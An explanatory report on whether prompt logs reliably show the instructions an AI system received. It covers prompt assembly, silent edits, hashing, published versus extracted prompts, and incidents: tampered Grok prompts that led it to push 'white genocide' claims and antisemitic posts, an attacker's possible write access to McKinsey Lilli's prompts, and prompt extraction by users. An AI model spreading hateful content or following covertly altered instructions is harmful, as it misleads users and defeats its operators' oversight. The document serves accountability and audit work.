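# Whether a Logged System Prompt Shows the Instructions an AI System Used

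## How instructions reach a model and what a log records

A system prompt is a set of instructions, written in ordinary text, that a developer or operator places before the user's messages to govern how an AI model behaves. A bank's system prompt might limit a chatbot to the bank's own products, and a public agency's might set out rules for sorting applications. Users normally do not see the system prompt. Many organisations that run such systems keep a prompt log, a record of which instructions applied to a given request. When someone disputes a decision, the log is a natural place to look for the reason.

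### Who writes the instructions

More than one party gives a model instructions, and the names for their contributions vary. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, sets out one scheme in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Each message has a role: system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, and user messages from the person typing. Under this scheme, the text that most people call the system prompt is a developer message. According to OpenAI's guide to the "harmony" format, which its openly downloadable gpt-oss models use, the system message holds the model's identity, the current date, the level of reasoning effort and the built-in tools, while the application's instructions go in the developer message. OpenAI's API reference states that developer messages replaced the earlier system messages from the o1 models onward.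 An investigator who finds an empty "system" field in a log should therefore check which convention the software followed before concluding that the model had no instructions.

A system prompt's value as evidence comes mostly from its rank. Instructions in the developer or system role take precedence over the user's, according to OpenAI's description of its response format. The prompt is also readable, unlike a model's internal parameters, and the same wording usually governs thousands of cases. But precedence is a design aim, and OpenAI concedes in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. If a prompt tells a model to refuse late claims and the model refuses one, the prompt seems to explain the refusal, but it may not.

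### Four claims

People who rely on a prompt log usually rely on four claims at once, and each can fail while the others hold.

- Integrity: the record is unchanged since someone or something wrote it.
- Accuracy: the record was accurate and complete at the time of writing.
- Delivery: the recorded text is what the model read.
- Influence: that text influenced the decision.

Write-once storage provides good evidence that log entries haven't been altered, but no evidence that they were accurate when written, since software can write a wrong entry to permanent storage. Even an accurate record of what an application sent can differ from what the model received. The model may also not follow an instruction it receives, or may reach the same answer without it.

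### From stored text to output

In a hypothetical case, a city council runs an assistant that sorts claims for a heating grant. One line of its system prompt is an instruction to send any claim to a caseworker if the claimant's savings are above a set limit.

The line starts as a template, a text with gaps for values, which the council may keep in its source code, in a database or in a prompt-management service. OpenAI's *Enhanced Prompt Management* describes one such service that OpenAI has offered. A stored prompt combines messages, tool definitions and model settings, has versions and accepts variables, and the application sends only an identifier and the values to fill in. The sample request in that announcement names no version, so the service chooses one, while the sample in OpenAI's later guide, *Migrate from prompt objects*, names version 1. A log that copies either request records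 the identifier but not the instructions, and the log entry stays the same if someone edits the stored text. OpenAI's list of deprecations gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for stored prompts. After that date, a developer who logged identifiers without keeping the texts may be unable to retrieve the instructions.

Next the application fills in the variables. Suppose the savings limit comes from a settings table and is £10,000. If a clerk changes it to £1,000, the instruction changes but the template stays the same, so even a full log of the template would not show the change. The change would appear in the resolved prompt, which is the complete text sent into the model for one request, after all templates, variables and additions have been filled in.

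OpenAI now advises developers to move prompts into source code, and OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends versioned helper functions and reviewing prompt changes alongside the product changes they support. This gives a dependable history of the template, but not of the texts the function produced. The OpenAI migration guide also suggests managing rollouts and experiments through feature flags, which turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others. Two claimants on the same morning could then get different wording from the same software release, so the log needs to include the flag's state as well as the release number.

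The application then puts together a request containing the instructions, the conversation so far and any tools the model may use. OpenAI lets a developer continue a conversation by citing the previous response, but the instructions from that response do not carry over, according to OpenAI's reference page. A developer who overlooks this may send the second message of a conversation with no system prompt, yet a log that stores the prompt once per conversation would show it as applying throughout. Developers can also send "assistant" messages that no model generated, so the application may have written an earlier answer in the log.

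Some organisations route requests through a gateway, a program between the application and the model provider. A gateway might strip out personal data, add a safety notice or redirect the request to a different model. The council's application log records requests before they reach the gateway, so it would not show these changes. They would appear in a log taken where requests leave the gateway.

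The provider can add text as well. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes what happens when a developer supplies tools (functions that the application runs when the model calls them, such as a lookup of a claimant's savings). The API builds a longer system prompt around the developer's own. This prompt contains, in order, a sentence about the available tools, formatting instructions, tool definitions, the developer's text, and the tool configuration. The page shows only a placeholder for the formatting instructions, so a developer can know that the extra text exists but cannot reproduce it word for word.

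According to the same page, developers can force some Claude models to use a tool. The API then writes the opening of the model's reply, and the model gives no explanation before the tool call, even if the prompt asks for one. An investigator who saw a request to explain each referral in the council's logged prompt, but found no explanations, might well blame the model by mistake.

OpenAI's additions are harder to see. The OpenAI Model Spec states that OpenAI may insert system messages to steer the assistant, and that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain. These messages outrank the developer's. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This limits what the hidden text may do in those products, but it does not give anyone a copy. It is unclear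 how often OpenAI inserts text for API customers. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in February 2026, is titled as a complaint that an injected date breaks evaluations. The title is weak evidence by itself, but a line with the current date is a standard part of the harmony system message.

Text can also be left out of the model's input. ChatGPT truncates conversations that are too long for the model to process, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. A complete transcript would then contain more text than the model received.

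The input up to this point is a list of messages, but a model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software represents as numbers. The chat template is the code that turns the messages into that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for the company's Transformers library, compares two models fine-tuned from the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses markers at the start and end of each user message, while Zephyr-7B uses a marker naming each speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Changing the template could therefore alter the council's decisions without changing a word of the logged prompt.

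Anyone who runs an open model can make such a change. The template is stored with the tokenizer, the component that converts text to tokens, and Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* includes guidance on writing one. A template can also add instructions. An older guide, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, switches off a "default system prompt" setting in its example for Meta's Llama 2. If a setting like that were left on, the model could receive a system prompt that nobody at the council wrote. Rendering can also remove material. The OpenAI harmony guide tells developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning from the input once the model has given a final answer, with an exception for tool calls. A log that keeps the reasoning then contains text that was not in the model's input on the next turn.

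A record of the tokens as they enter the model would cover all of these changes and give the most direct support for the delivery claim. An organisation that runs its own model can make this record. A customer of a hosted model generally cannot, because the provider does the conversion on its own machines, but the customer can save the output and whatever the provider returns with it. OpenAI's response object includes a field for the instructions. This field is better evidence than a label in the customer's own database because it comes from the provider, but it covers the developer's instructions and cannot be taken as the whole input. The output is weaker evidence of the instructions, since it may show that a claim went to a caseworker without showing which text led to that result.

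### The case of version 14

Suppose the council logs only "prompt version 14" beside each decision. At 09:00 one Tuesday, someone edits the stored text of version 14 so that the assistant refuses claims above the savings limit instead of referring them to a caseworker. At 11:20 the assistant refuses a claim from a woman with £12,000 in savings. At 17:00 the same person restores the old wording. The woman complains, and three months later an investigator finds the log entry, opens version 14 and reads the restored wording, which sends claims like hers to a caseworker.

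The model followed the text it received, although it appears to have disregarded its instructions. The integrity claim holds because nobody altered the log, but the accuracy claim fails. The entry recorded the right version number without the text, so the investigator looked up the text in a store whose contents had changed since the decision.

A hash would have exposed the problem. A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a text, which changes if any character of the text changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the text is one line or a whole book. If the application had computed the hash of the prompt text it fetched for each request, and logged it with the decision, the investigator could have compared those values with the hash of the text now in the store. In shortened, invented form:

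| Time of decision | Logged label | Logged hash | Hash of the text now stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:40 | version 14 | 5e1c… | 5e1c… |
| 11:20 | version 14 | b207… | 5e1c… |
| 16:45 | version 14 | b207… | 5e1c… |
| 17:10 | version 14 | 5e1c… | 5e1c… |

The label stays the same throughout, but the hashes show that the decisions at 11:20 and 16:45 were based on some other text. If claims come in steadily, the hashes also date the edit and its reversal to within a few minutes.

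They do not show what the other text was, because there is no practical way to recover a paragraph from its hash. If a draft turns up in someone's email, the investigator can hash it and check for a match with b207… in the log. A nightly backup would not help, because the old wording was back by the evening. If the editor had changed only the savings limit, a short script could try every whole number of pounds up to £100,000 until one matched, but a reworded sentence has far too many possible versions to try. The hash also does not show how much changed, because a stray space and a reversed rule both produce a completely different value.

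The council can solve this by storing the text of each distinct prompt once, filed under its hash, and logging the hash with every decision. This takes very little storage, since a council that makes thousands of decisions a day may change its prompt only a few times a year.

The usefulness of a logged hash depends on what the application hashes. If the application copies a value that the store computed when someone first created version 14, the log will show the old hash even after someone edits the text. A hash of the template alone would miss the clerk's change to the settings table. A hash of the whole resolved prompt would catch that change, but it also differs for every claimant, so a mismatch between two decisions is weak evidence that the instructions changed. It makes sense to log both hashes, and to keep the resolved prompt itself where privacy rules allow. Neither hash covers text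 that a gateway or provider adds afterwards, so the delivery claim remains unproven. A person who can rewrite both the prompt and the log can also replace the hash, a problem that hash chains and digital signatures address.

The mismatch at 11:20 would look the same regardless of who edited the prompt or why. The editor might be an intruder or a bribed employee who wanted certain claims refused and restored the text to hide the change. It might be a team leader with a backlog who meant no harm and had a password for the prompt store, but had no authority to change the rules. Or it might be the person who maintains the prompt, trying out a wording that a manager had approved by telephone and forgetting to give it a new version number. Each of these edits is a silent change, meaning one that leaves no trace in the records an investigator would consult, and each leaves the claimant with the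 same wrong explanation.

To tell a forgotten update, the team leader's shortcut and a malicious edit apart, the investigator also needs records of who logged in to the prompt store, who approved what, and what the staff wrote to each other that day. Reviewing prompts as part of the source code, as OpenAI recommends, should catch most forgotten updates and makes the team leader's shortcut harder. It does much less against someone who can bypass the review and also has access to the log. Where malice is a real possibility, the investigator has to assume that the editor may have altered the log too, so even an entry that matches the stored text perfectly offers little reassurance.

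## Incidents in which instructions were changed or could have been

The edit to version 14 is hypothetical, but real systems have run on instructions that their operators later disowned. Three episodes in 2025 involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that publicly answers questions on the social network X. In a fourth case, from 2026, a security company reported that an outsider could have rewritten the instructions of Lilli, an internal AI tool at the consulting firm McKinsey, though there is no report that anyone did.

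### Grok, February 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its "thought process". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok displayed text stating that it had an explicit instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on X and wrote that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he added that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out and that Musk was never involved.

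Babuschkin's confirmation is the strongest evidence in this case. Users had only Grok's own output, and a model can produce a convincing instruction that it never received. They could get that output because xAI did not stop Grok from revealing its prompt. Babuschkin said this was deliberate. His post is no longer on X, but Willison (2025), *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, includes a screenshot of it.

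Outsiders could see the current prompt, but they had no official dated copies to compare it with because xAI did not start publishing its prompts until May. They couldn't establish when the line was added or how many answers it affected, and the account that a well-meaning employee added it rests on Babuschkin's word.

Removing the line did not fully restore Grok's earlier answers either. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder speculates that xAI may have adjusted the model in another way, such as further training, but Grok's answers also depend on material it gathers from X and the web, which changes daily. If the prompt was the same, even a perfect prompt log would not explain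 the shift.

### Grok, May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. One such reply was to a question about how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The behaviour lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with documenting it first, and CNBC then reproduced it with its own questions. X and xAI had not answered a request for comment when Axios published *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) that evening.

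xAI gave its explanation late the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. At about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it circumvented xAI's existing code review for prompt changes. xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invite public comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

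A time that precise suggests xAI had an internal record of the edit, such as a deployment log, but the statement did not include one. The time is also ambiguous by an hour, because California was on daylight time in May and "PST" strictly means standard time. More importantly, xAI gave no time for the reversal, so outsiders could not reliably tell which of that day's replies Grok generated under the altered prompt.

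VentureBeat noted that xAI named no one and did not say what the edit contained or how it got past review. xAI's admission that its review had failed is fairly credible because it was embarrassing. Its claim that the edit was unauthorised deserves more caution, because the claim suited the company and xAI offered nothing to check it against.

Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View* that the altered prompt never became public, so they could not include it in their study of how to detect such changes from a model's answers. The available substitutes are poor evidence of its wording. In a news report stored by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, one Grok reply described white genocide as something "I'm instructed to accept as real". But when CNBC asked whether Grok was programmed to promote the idea, the answer was no. The Decoder shows a longer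 text presented as the temporary prompt, but this also came from Grok, via the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. A later Grok reply blamed "some rogue employee", but it is not independent confirmation of xAI's statement, which was already on X and which Grok could have drawn on.

The public record of the outputs is also incomplete. According to The Decoder, X appears to have systematically deleted the replies in question, so outsiders have to rely largely on screenshots and press reports.

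The missing text left open whether the edit also led to a Grok reply on 15 May that cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The purported prompt reportedly called for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives", so if it was genuine, the same edit might explain both episodes. As of The Decoder's update on 19 May, xAI had not clarified whether they were connected. With the text of the edit and the time of its reversal, an investigator could have checked whether the edit contained such an instruction and was still in force when Grok posted the reply.

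### Grok, July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. The new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as long as they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

The published change seemed to be the obvious cause. Czopek's article, dated 10 July, opens with the change and quotes an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute who warned that one sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses.

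xAI's own explanation, which it posted late on Friday 11 July, was different. According to the text in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI updated an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that were no longer supposed to be in use. It was live for 16 hours, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. Pacific or 6 p.m. Eastern on 8 July. This fits Czopek's timeline, in which a post from Grok's account at around 6 p.m. Eastern described the earlier posts as an unacceptable error.

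To find the responsible text, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove part of an input and see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines:

- One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct.
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply.
- The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

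According to xAI, these lines caused Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values in some cases and to reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech.

Willison found that the "tell it like it is" line never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. He does not mention the other two lines. If xAI's account is right, the absence of that one line shows that Grok was given instructions missing from the public record. In that case, anyone who consulted the published prompt on 8 July would have seen an incomplete text containing a plausible but possibly wrong explanation. Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the repository manually, and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt is deployed.

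xAI's account appears incomplete. An ablation can show that the posts stop when the old lines are removed, but this doesn't rule out that the published line about politically incorrect claims was also necessary. xAI gives the conclusions of the tests but no outputs that others could examine. It also puts the phrase "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, although the line it had just quoted is worded differently.

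The remedies from May did not prevent this episode. The published prompts lacked at least one of the blamed lines. xAI said it first saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but by its own figures the update stayed live until mid-afternoon. Extra review of prompt edits may not have applied, because xAI described the cause as a code update, and code can bring back an old instruction without anyone editing the current prompt. An investigator therefore needs the history of both the prompt and the code that assembles it.

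Asking the chatbot for its instructions exposed the February edit, but it is not a dependable alternative. Willison relayed an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, a version costing $300 a month, would not show its system prompt. He later added that a display fault might be the cause. He also said Grok 4 Heavy might be running searches that returned the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, in which case the text on screen would not be its own instructions.

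### McKinsey's Lilli, March 2026

McKinsey built its AI platform, Lilli, for its more than 43,000 employees, who use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security start-up CodeWall, reports that the company's automated hacking agent broke into Lilli on 28 February 2026. Without a password, the agent gained read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. Part of the system accepted requests without a login and handled some of their content unsafely, a conventional web security flaw. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them without changing the software. CodeWall adds that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail".

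It is unclear how many prompts could have been edited. The Stack quotes a security director at another company who said 95 system prompts were writable. CodeWall itself counted 95 "configs" across 12 types of model, in a category that combines system prompts with model configurations. Its post lists these configs among the findings beyond the database, but says elsewhere that the prompts were in the database.

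The claim about logs is too strong. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, considers the vulnerability credible, but argues in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) that whether tampering is detectable depends on the target's database audit logs, configuration versions and anomaly detection. CodeWall's post does not describe which of these McKinsey had, and an outside tester would usually have difficulty seeing them. The warning would still apply to a log like the council's, which records only a version label, so a database audit log might hold the only trace of an edit.

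McKinsey responded in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool*, dated 11 March 2026. It confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information. Kiledjian recounts that Jessica Lyons had already reported a similar response in The Register. D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* dates that response to 9 March.

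McKinsey's statement does not mention prompts. Someone could alter a prompt by writing to the database without reading client data, so a finding that nobody accessed client data does not rule out tampering. But there is no report of an altered prompt, and CodeWall claims only that altering one was possible.

Outsiders can check little of CodeWall's account. The post contains no screenshots or proof-of-concept code, according to Kiledjian, and it does not clearly distinguish data the agent could have reached from data it retrieved. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, concludes that the public record supports the general outline of the incident but not every number or step. CodeWall also has a commercial interest, since it sells automated security testing, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* notes that the hack also advertises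 the company. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey probably saw the passage about prompts and left it in, which gives the passage modest support, but Price is the only source for McKinsey's review.

Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. If it was open for that long, the doubt also applies to answers Lilli gave well before CodeWall arrived. A consultant defending advice from 2025 would need evidence of the prompt Lilli was using at the time. Old backups might provide some evidence, but not of an edit as short-lived as the one to version 14.

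### Why these cases give no rate

People learned of each case because something conspicuous happened in public or because someone chose to publish.

| Case | First public sign | Changed text available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An instruction in Grok's displayed reasoning | One line, which an xAI co-founder confirmed |
| Grok, May 2025 | Replies about South Africa to unrelated questions | None from xAI |
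| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Three lines, which xAI quoted afterwards |
| Lilli, March 2026 | A security company's blog post | No reported change |

If N silent changes happen and each has a probability p of becoming public, the expected number of public cases is N × p. Three known cases would fit six changes that each had a 50% chance of discovery, or 300 changes that each had a 1% chance. The cases alone are not enough to choose between these figures. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of deployed systems or prompt edits, which is unknown.

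Some changes are also easier to discover than others. Grok answers in public, and people are likely to notice if it responds to a question about HBO by discussing South Africa. If someone lowered the savings limit in the council's grant assistant from £10,000 to £9,000, a few more claims would go to a caseworker, but each claimant would see only their own letter. Kröger and Barkett note that shifts in framing can affect people's judgement even when they are too subtle to recognise, and that without a systematic method it is difficult to tell a real change from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent crude edits.

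Openness also affects which incidents are discovered. Users caught the February instruction because xAI let Grok reveal its prompt. According to CodeWall, its agent suggested McKinsey as a target partly because the firm had a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A company that hides its prompts and has no such policy may look safer only because outsiders find less. Incident catalogues have the same bias because they are compiled from published reports. For example, the editors of the AI Incident Database classed Lilli as an incident based on a report's allegations.

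OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt after critics said the model was too sycophantic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions*. A similar change made without such criticism would be less likely to attract coverage.

The known causes, like the known cases, are not a representative sample. All three explanations of the Grok incidents come from xAI or its staff, and they describe either an employee acting without approval or a faulty update. A company that changed a prompt on purpose and wanted to hide it would have no reason to publish an explanation. The small number of known cases is therefore not evidence that the logged prompt for a single disputed decision is probably correct.

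## What published prompts and ordinary logs leave out

Before asking for special access, an investigator can look for an AI system's instructions in the prompts that some companies publish and in the logs that the system's operator keeps in normal use. Both often omit text the model received, in many cases because the company chose to withhold it or the logging software was designed to exclude it.

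### What companies publish

Most large developers publish no system prompts for their main models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) covers eight developers and lists published prompts for only two, Anthropic and xAI. It reports no transparency about the prompts of frontier systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

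xAI keeps its prompts in a public GitHub repository, which it opened after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. In October 2025, xAI described the contents in one line, as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X. The Institute's list from the following month is longer. It adds the "Grok Explain" feature and the prefix prompts that xAI injects for Grok models served through its API. Publishing the prefixes helps businesses that build on Grok, because a developer who did not write this text would not normally have it in a log.

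Willison could not find one of the lines that xAI blamed for the July 2025 posts anywhere in the company's published prompt history. The Institute therefore gives xAI too much credit, for at least one period, when it says the company regularly releases the full text of its prompts.

The published files are also templates. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, a third-party summary of the repository, identifies the format as Jinja2, which lets software insert or drop passages when it builds a prompt. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese repost of the files from May 2025, includes the Grok 3 template. In that template, a line about searching the web and X appears unless the `disable_search` switch is on, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations appears only if `enable_memory` is on. The two switches allow four prompts, and the repository does not record which one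 a user's chat received.

Some of xAI's instructions are in a separate file whose name, `grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2`, suggests that xAI adds the text at each turn of a conversation. Willison (2025) reported an edit to this file in July 2025 that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked". GitHub stores each edit as a dated commit, or saved change, so outsiders could see even this three-word addition. The commit date is weaker evidence of when Grok began using the text, because xAI was updating the repository by hand.

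Anthropic has published prompts for Claude's web interface and mobile apps since August 2024, according to the Institute. In March 2026, *System prompts*, the index page for these texts, called them the "core" prompts and noted that updates to them do not apply to the Claude API. According to a later edition of the page, the text published for current models is a single version of the core prompt, which Anthropic uses only in certain chats that cannot search the web. The versions used in all other chats, such as those with search enabled, do not appear there. Readers of the March wording could easily have assumed that the published text was the prompt behind every Claude chat.

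Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the pages also do not cover Claude Code or Claude Cowork. The exclusion of the API will matter most for many investigations. If the council had built its grant assistant on the Claude API, the published prompts would be irrelevant to its decisions.

Anthropic dates its published prompts. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of one model's page, has an entry for 1 September 2026, and the page for Haiku 4.5 has entries for 15 October 2025 and 18 January 2026. A model's published prompt seems to change infrequently. By November 2025, the Institute had counted three "updates" each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and one each for three newer models. These figures appear to include the original prompt, since Willison counts two later changes for Opus 4. The model's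 name stayed the same throughout, so an undated screenshot labelled "Opus 4" could belong with any of three published prompts.

Willison has turned Anthropic's pages into a Git repository that makes the versions easy to compare. He back-dated its commits to match Anthropic's dates, so they are not independent evidence of when a prompt went live. But the script that maintains the collection now runs daily, so people should be able to notice if Anthropic rewrites an old entry.

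### Published prompts compared with extracted ones

Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions. These copies may contain errors, but they allow a rough check on the published prompt.

In May 2025, *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compared the prompt Anthropic had published with an extracted copy. The extracted copy began with the published material, followed by tool descriptions that Anthropic had left out. The instructions for the search tool alone came to 6,471 tokens. They limited Claude to one short quotation from a source per response, banned song lyrics in any form, and told it never to admit copyright infringement, even if a user accused it. The published prompt therefore lacked instructions that could explain why Claude would not quote a page it had just found. In April 2026, Willison noted that tool descriptions were still missing.

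Such gaps can mislead people about when a rule began. The published prompt for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, has a long section against reproducing lyrics that is absent from the one for Fable 5. The extracted Claude 4 text contained a similar ban for chats with search more than a year earlier, so a reader who compared only the two published prompts could wrongly conclude that the policy was new. Willison connects the Fable 5.1 section with a lawsuit by music publishers, and the lawsuit may explain why Anthropic extended the ban or moved it into the core prompt.

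A rule can also seem to disappear. The published Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, but the Fable 5.1 prompt does not mention this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules for ending conversations. It attributed them to one of several blocks that follow the core prompt when certain features are on. By its account, other blocks cover memory, past chats, web search and file creation.

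This account is a model's description of its own input, which is weak evidence for the wording or even the existence of a particular block. Anthropic's later statement that it uses unpublished versions makes the account more plausible overall but does not confirm the details. If the account is right, Anthropic moved the rule, and a reader of the published prompts would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped it.

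Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, worked from a GitHub collection of leaked prompts, although Anthropic had published its own text six days earlier. A leaked copy may include more of the prompt, but no company vouches for it. An instruction's presence in the official text is fairly good evidence that the product used it in at least some chats, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model didn't receive it.

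### What logging tools record by default

An operator's software has the instructions when it sends a request, so it could easily save them. Whether it does often depends on the default settings of a logging tool.

Many tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that software records about its own operation, such as timings and errors. The 2025 text of its *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* defines an event for the system instructions passed to a model. It also states that, by default, tools should not capture fields containing user input, model output or "other potentially sensitive and verbose data". The rule does not name system prompts, but they are often long and sometimes sensitive, so a tool that follows it would probably leave their text out.

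OpenTelemetry has since changed its conventions. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, says the newer ones make recording prompt and response content opt-in because it routinely contains personal data. It lists the core fields as the type of operation, the provider, the model requested, the model that responded, and the numbers of input and output tokens. A record with only these fields for the 11:20 refusal in the council example would show the model and the length of its input, but not the instruction to refuse.

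The input token count might still be useful. If the council sent the same test claim every hour, a sudden change in the count would suggest that someone had changed the prompt or the software around it. Such a change would be much harder to spot with real claims, which vary in length. An edit that left the number of tokens the same would not show up at all.

Even with content capture turned on, the instructions may be recorded in different places. The newer conventions include a field called `gen_ai.system_instructions`, which OpenTelemetry defines as instructions provided separately from the chat history. An application that sends its instructions as the first message of the conversation might leave this field empty, and older tools may not use it at all. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that tools built on version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep their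 old format by default, and that operators can switch to the latest one with a setting. An investigator therefore needs to know which version a tool followed on the day of the decision before drawing conclusions from an empty field.

Operators have three main reasons for leaving prompts out of logs, and the reasons are not equally strong:

- Personal data is a good reason to be careful with a resolved prompt, which may contain a claimant's name and savings. It is a weak reason to omit the template, which normally contains nothing about any individual.
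- Confidentiality can matter if the prompt reveals business rules or security measures, because engineers and outside vendors often have access to logs. The operator can keep the text in a restricted store and put only its hash in the ordinary log.
- Storage is a real cost if the operator saves the full text every time. At about four characters per token, Claude's 6,471 tokens of search instructions come to some 26 kilobytes, or 26 gigabytes over a million requests. Saving each distinct template once removes nearly all of this.

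### Identifiers in place of text

A log can also contain a reference to instructions stored elsewhere, such as the identifier of an OpenAI stored prompt. If a request doesn't specify a version, the log should include the version the service used or, better, the text itself.

Other platforms also store configurations that developers can change. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 September 2026 announce a command that creates and updates agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks. If an agent's configuration includes its instructions, recording only the agent's identifier creates the same problem as "version 14". The application should also log the reference for every turn, since instructions do not always carry over between turns.

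### Prompt edits in source code

Keeping prompts in source code avoids much of this trouble, because version-control software such as Git preserves the old and new wording of every committed edit. Developers may still leave an edit unexplained. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) measured how often developers of public projects explained their prompt edits.

The researchers started from an existing dataset of prompts in Python projects on GitHub. They removed fragments of fewer than 15 words and kept projects with at least 50 stars (a measure of popularity), 10 contributors and six months of activity. They then traced the files through their Git history up to 1 August 2024 and found 1,262 distinct prompt changes in 243 repositories.

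Of the 931 commit messages in this dataset, 204 (21.9%) mentioned a change to a prompt. Most of these were no more informative than "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". Only 62 of the 931 (6.7%) gave any detail about the change or its purpose.

A language model picked out the 204 messages, and the researchers sorted them by hand. They could catch messages the model had included by mistake, but not ones it had missed, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The sample also excludes private business software and prompts kept in databases, where habits could be better or worse.

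Many of the uninformative messages have an innocent explanation: developers who add a feature naturally describe the feature. Tafreshipour and colleagues classed 59.7% of the prompt-changing commits as feature development. That percentage is approximate because a language model also produced this classification, using an approach that was only 51% accurate in earlier work.

About 64% of the prompt edits added, changed or removed content, while about 5% corrected spelling or grammar. An investigator who reads only the commit messages would miss many changes that could affect a model's answers.

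Git keeps the text of these changes, so they are not silent in the sense used here, but the reasons for them are missing. In the council's case, Git history could show that someone had replaced a referral with a refusal, while the commit message was only "Update prompts".

Even the full text of a prompt does not always show what the prompt required. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt inconsistent. In one, a developer told the model to write code in pieces of 150 lines instead of 400, but left in a later request for the next 400 lines. Pieces of either length would follow some part of those instructions.

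The researchers also tried to run prompts from before and after documented changes. They found suitable test cases or example inputs in only seven of 101 projects. Many of the others had no tests for the parts that used a language model, and many prompts contained values that the software filled in from users, databases or outside services. The repositories preserved the templates but often lacked the information needed to rebuild the resolved prompts.

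### Unofficial intermediaries

None of these records shows what happens after a request leaves the customer's systems. The risk is greatest when a customer uses a model through a reseller that does not disclose how it handles requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests.

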